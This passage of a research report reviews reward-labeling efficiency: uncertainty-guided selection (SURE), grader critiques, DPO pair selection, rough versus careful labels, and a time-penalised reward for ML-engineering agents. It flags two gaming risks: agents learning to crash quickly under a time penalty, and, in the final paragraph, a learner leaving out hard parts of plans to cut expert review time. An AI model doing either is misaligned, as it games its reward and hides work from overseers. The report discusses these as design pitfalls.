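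The best sets of labels covered states along the best route, states from which the agent could get back to it, and, early on, states with penalties. A greedy search that added one state at a time came close to the best possible set, but it had to train and test a policy for every candidate, so choosing 25 states out of 50 takes 950 policy tests. The search makes sense only if the developer can reuse the selection, as Chaudhari and colleagues did on new data from the same task.

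Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, built on this work by combining uncertainty with relevance. Their method, SURE, trains a reward model on the labels collected so far and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. It then scores each unlabeled state and action by

$$\rho(s,a) \times \frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}$$

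where $\sigma$ is the reward model's uncertainty and $\rho$ is mainly a measure of how readily the agent can get from there to the states that currently look most valuable. A small part of $\rho$ follows the recorded data instead, in case those early value estimates are wrong. The product is low if either factor is low, so the method ignores both well-understood states and uncertain states that a good policy would rarely pass through.

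The table gives the share of states that needed labels before the learner reached 90% of the performance it had with every reward:

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Reachability alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.12% | 1.47% | 0.50% | 1.79% |
| Large maze | 0.09% | 2.52% | 2.10% | 2.70% |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.45% | 0.59% | 2.49% | 2.65% |

In the large maze, SURE needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random choice but used about 20 times as much computation. With about four million recorded transitions, that is roughly 104,000 fewer labels. If the computation for a run with random choice cost $100, SURE would add $1,900, so it would save money whenever a label cost more than about two cents.

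Choosing states by uncertainty alone barely beat choosing them at random in the large maze, presumably because most of the uncertain states were far from any good route. The reduction in labels also depends on the target performance. To reach 80% of full performance on HalfCheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of states and random choice needed 0.36%. All of these rewards came from simulators, and people may find it harder to score one isolated moment of an attempt.

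### When selection made no difference

Ye and Benton used expert critiques to improve the prompts of their stand-in graders, and found no benefit over choosing outputs for critique at random. From a pool of about 100 outputs, they chose five to ten to inform each prompt, either at random, by how much the stand-in's own grades varied over ten attempts, or by how far the stand-in's judgement was from the expert's. The stand-in's grades matched the expert's about equally well with all three methods.

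The measure of variation may be part of the problem. The spread of ten grades from one model measures the model's inconsistency, which is closer to noise than to uncertainty about the reward. If the stand-in always overrates a gimmick, it may give a gimmicky story nearly the same high grade ten times, and the rule won't send that story to the expert, who should see it. The rule also divided the spread by the average grade, which favours weak stories. A spread of five points counts three times as much when the average is 25 as when it is 75.

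The rule based on disagreement with the expert doesn't have this flaw, but it failed too. It selects the stand-in's mistakes directly, which requires an expert judgement for every output in the pool. Some of the disagreements it found must have been noise in the expert's grades, but I suspect that the small number of examples mattered more. Two prompts written from the same examples differed in quality by more than the selection rules did, so variation in how the prompts were written could easily have hidden any benefit from better examples. DeepMind's method had about 300 rounds of updates in its first 20,000 labels, and each label changed the reward model's weights. Ye and Benton did not test selection with their fine-tuned stand-ins, where it would have had a better chance because those stand-ins learned from thousands of critiques.

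*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for selecting response pairs in online DPO, using models of up to seven billion parameters. The method first chose the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. It did not consistently beat random pairs, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The prompts came from sets of about 10,000 examples, so a small number of examples can't explain the negative result.

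Neither step of that method measures uncertainty about the reward. A prompt can have varied responses because there are many good ways to answer it, and a large implied difference often means that the model already expects one response to win. Oh and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a capable model's own responses are informative enough for a random sample to work well. The DeepMind result counts against this as a general rule, because selection helped there even though it also chose among the current model's responses. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and theirs was the only one of these language-model studies to train without a separate reward model.

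Selecting pairs made some runs more stable. With the smallest Gemma model and one of the judges, random pairs lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 10 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed.

The successful methods all keep an explicit estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, update it as labels arrive, and use each label to change the reward model's weights. This pattern comes from a few studies that differ in many other ways, so it is only a tentative guide. A developer can test a selection method by also labeling some outputs at random and checking whether the method's choices improve the reward model more per label.

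### A few careful labels or many rough ones

After deciding what to evaluate, a developer has to decide how much to spend on each judgement. In experiments published in 2024, Mallen and Belrose found that rough labels suit small budgets, careful labels suit large ones, and a mixture works best in between. Rough labels quickly teach a model the general direction, but after that, a few careful labels help more than additional rough ones.

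In the mixed range, rough labels can make up most of the dataset without taking most of the budget. With a budget of $257 and rough labels at a tenth of the price of careful ones, the best mixture was 90% rough labels, and those labels took just under half the money.

Mallen and Belrose also tried spending the careful labels on the examples where the model's prediction was closest to 50%, and separately tried adding two roughly labeled examples to the prompt:

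| Budget | Ordinary training | Careful labels for uncertain examples | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 87% | 88% |

Selection helped at only one of these budgets, and the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. It could make no difference at $65, because the best plan included no careful labels. Adding two examples to the prompt took almost no extra labeling and helped more at the other three budgets. Selection also forces the developer to stop between stages and wait for labels, which could take weeks with human experts.

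### Evaluations that take unequal time

The cost model at the start of this report gave every evaluation the same price, but an agent that writes machine-learning programs may wait five seconds for one score and an hour for the next. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, include that time in the reward. If a program earns score $r$ and runs for time $\delta$, the agent trains on

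$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

where $\hat{\rho}$ is an estimate, from earlier attempts, of how much reward a good policy earns per second. It acts as a price for time. Suppose one program scores 0.70 in 60 seconds and another scores 0.68 in ten. The slower program gains 0.02 points for 50 extra seconds, so it is worth running only if the price is below 0.0004 points per second.

Penalizing run time creates an incentive to fail quickly, because a program that crashes on its first line uses almost no time. Tian and Yang therefore penalize every failed program as if it had run for the full time limit, and also subtract 10 points.

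They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 22 machine-learning tasks. Given the same total time, the new reward improved results by an average of 19.2% over training on scores alone, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On one text-classification task, the agent trained on scores alone wrote a program that took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the agent penalized for time wrote a simpler one that took five seconds and had an error of 0.469. On a separate challenge to train a small language model quickly, the new method beat the target error by a margin 85.7% larger than the baseline's.

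These are gains per hour, and they don't show that the agent learned more from each program it ran. In their 2025 Kaggle study, Yang and colleagues instead gave slow programs more weight so that quick, mediocre ones would not dominate training. That suits a developer who wants the best final program and can wait for it, while a time penalty suits one with a fixed number of hours.

A developer could penalize the learner for using an expert's time in the same way, so that a plan that takes two hours to review has to be better to earn the same reward as one that takes ten minutes. None of these studies tried this. The learner might write clearer plans, but it might also learn to leave out the difficult parts that take longest to check.
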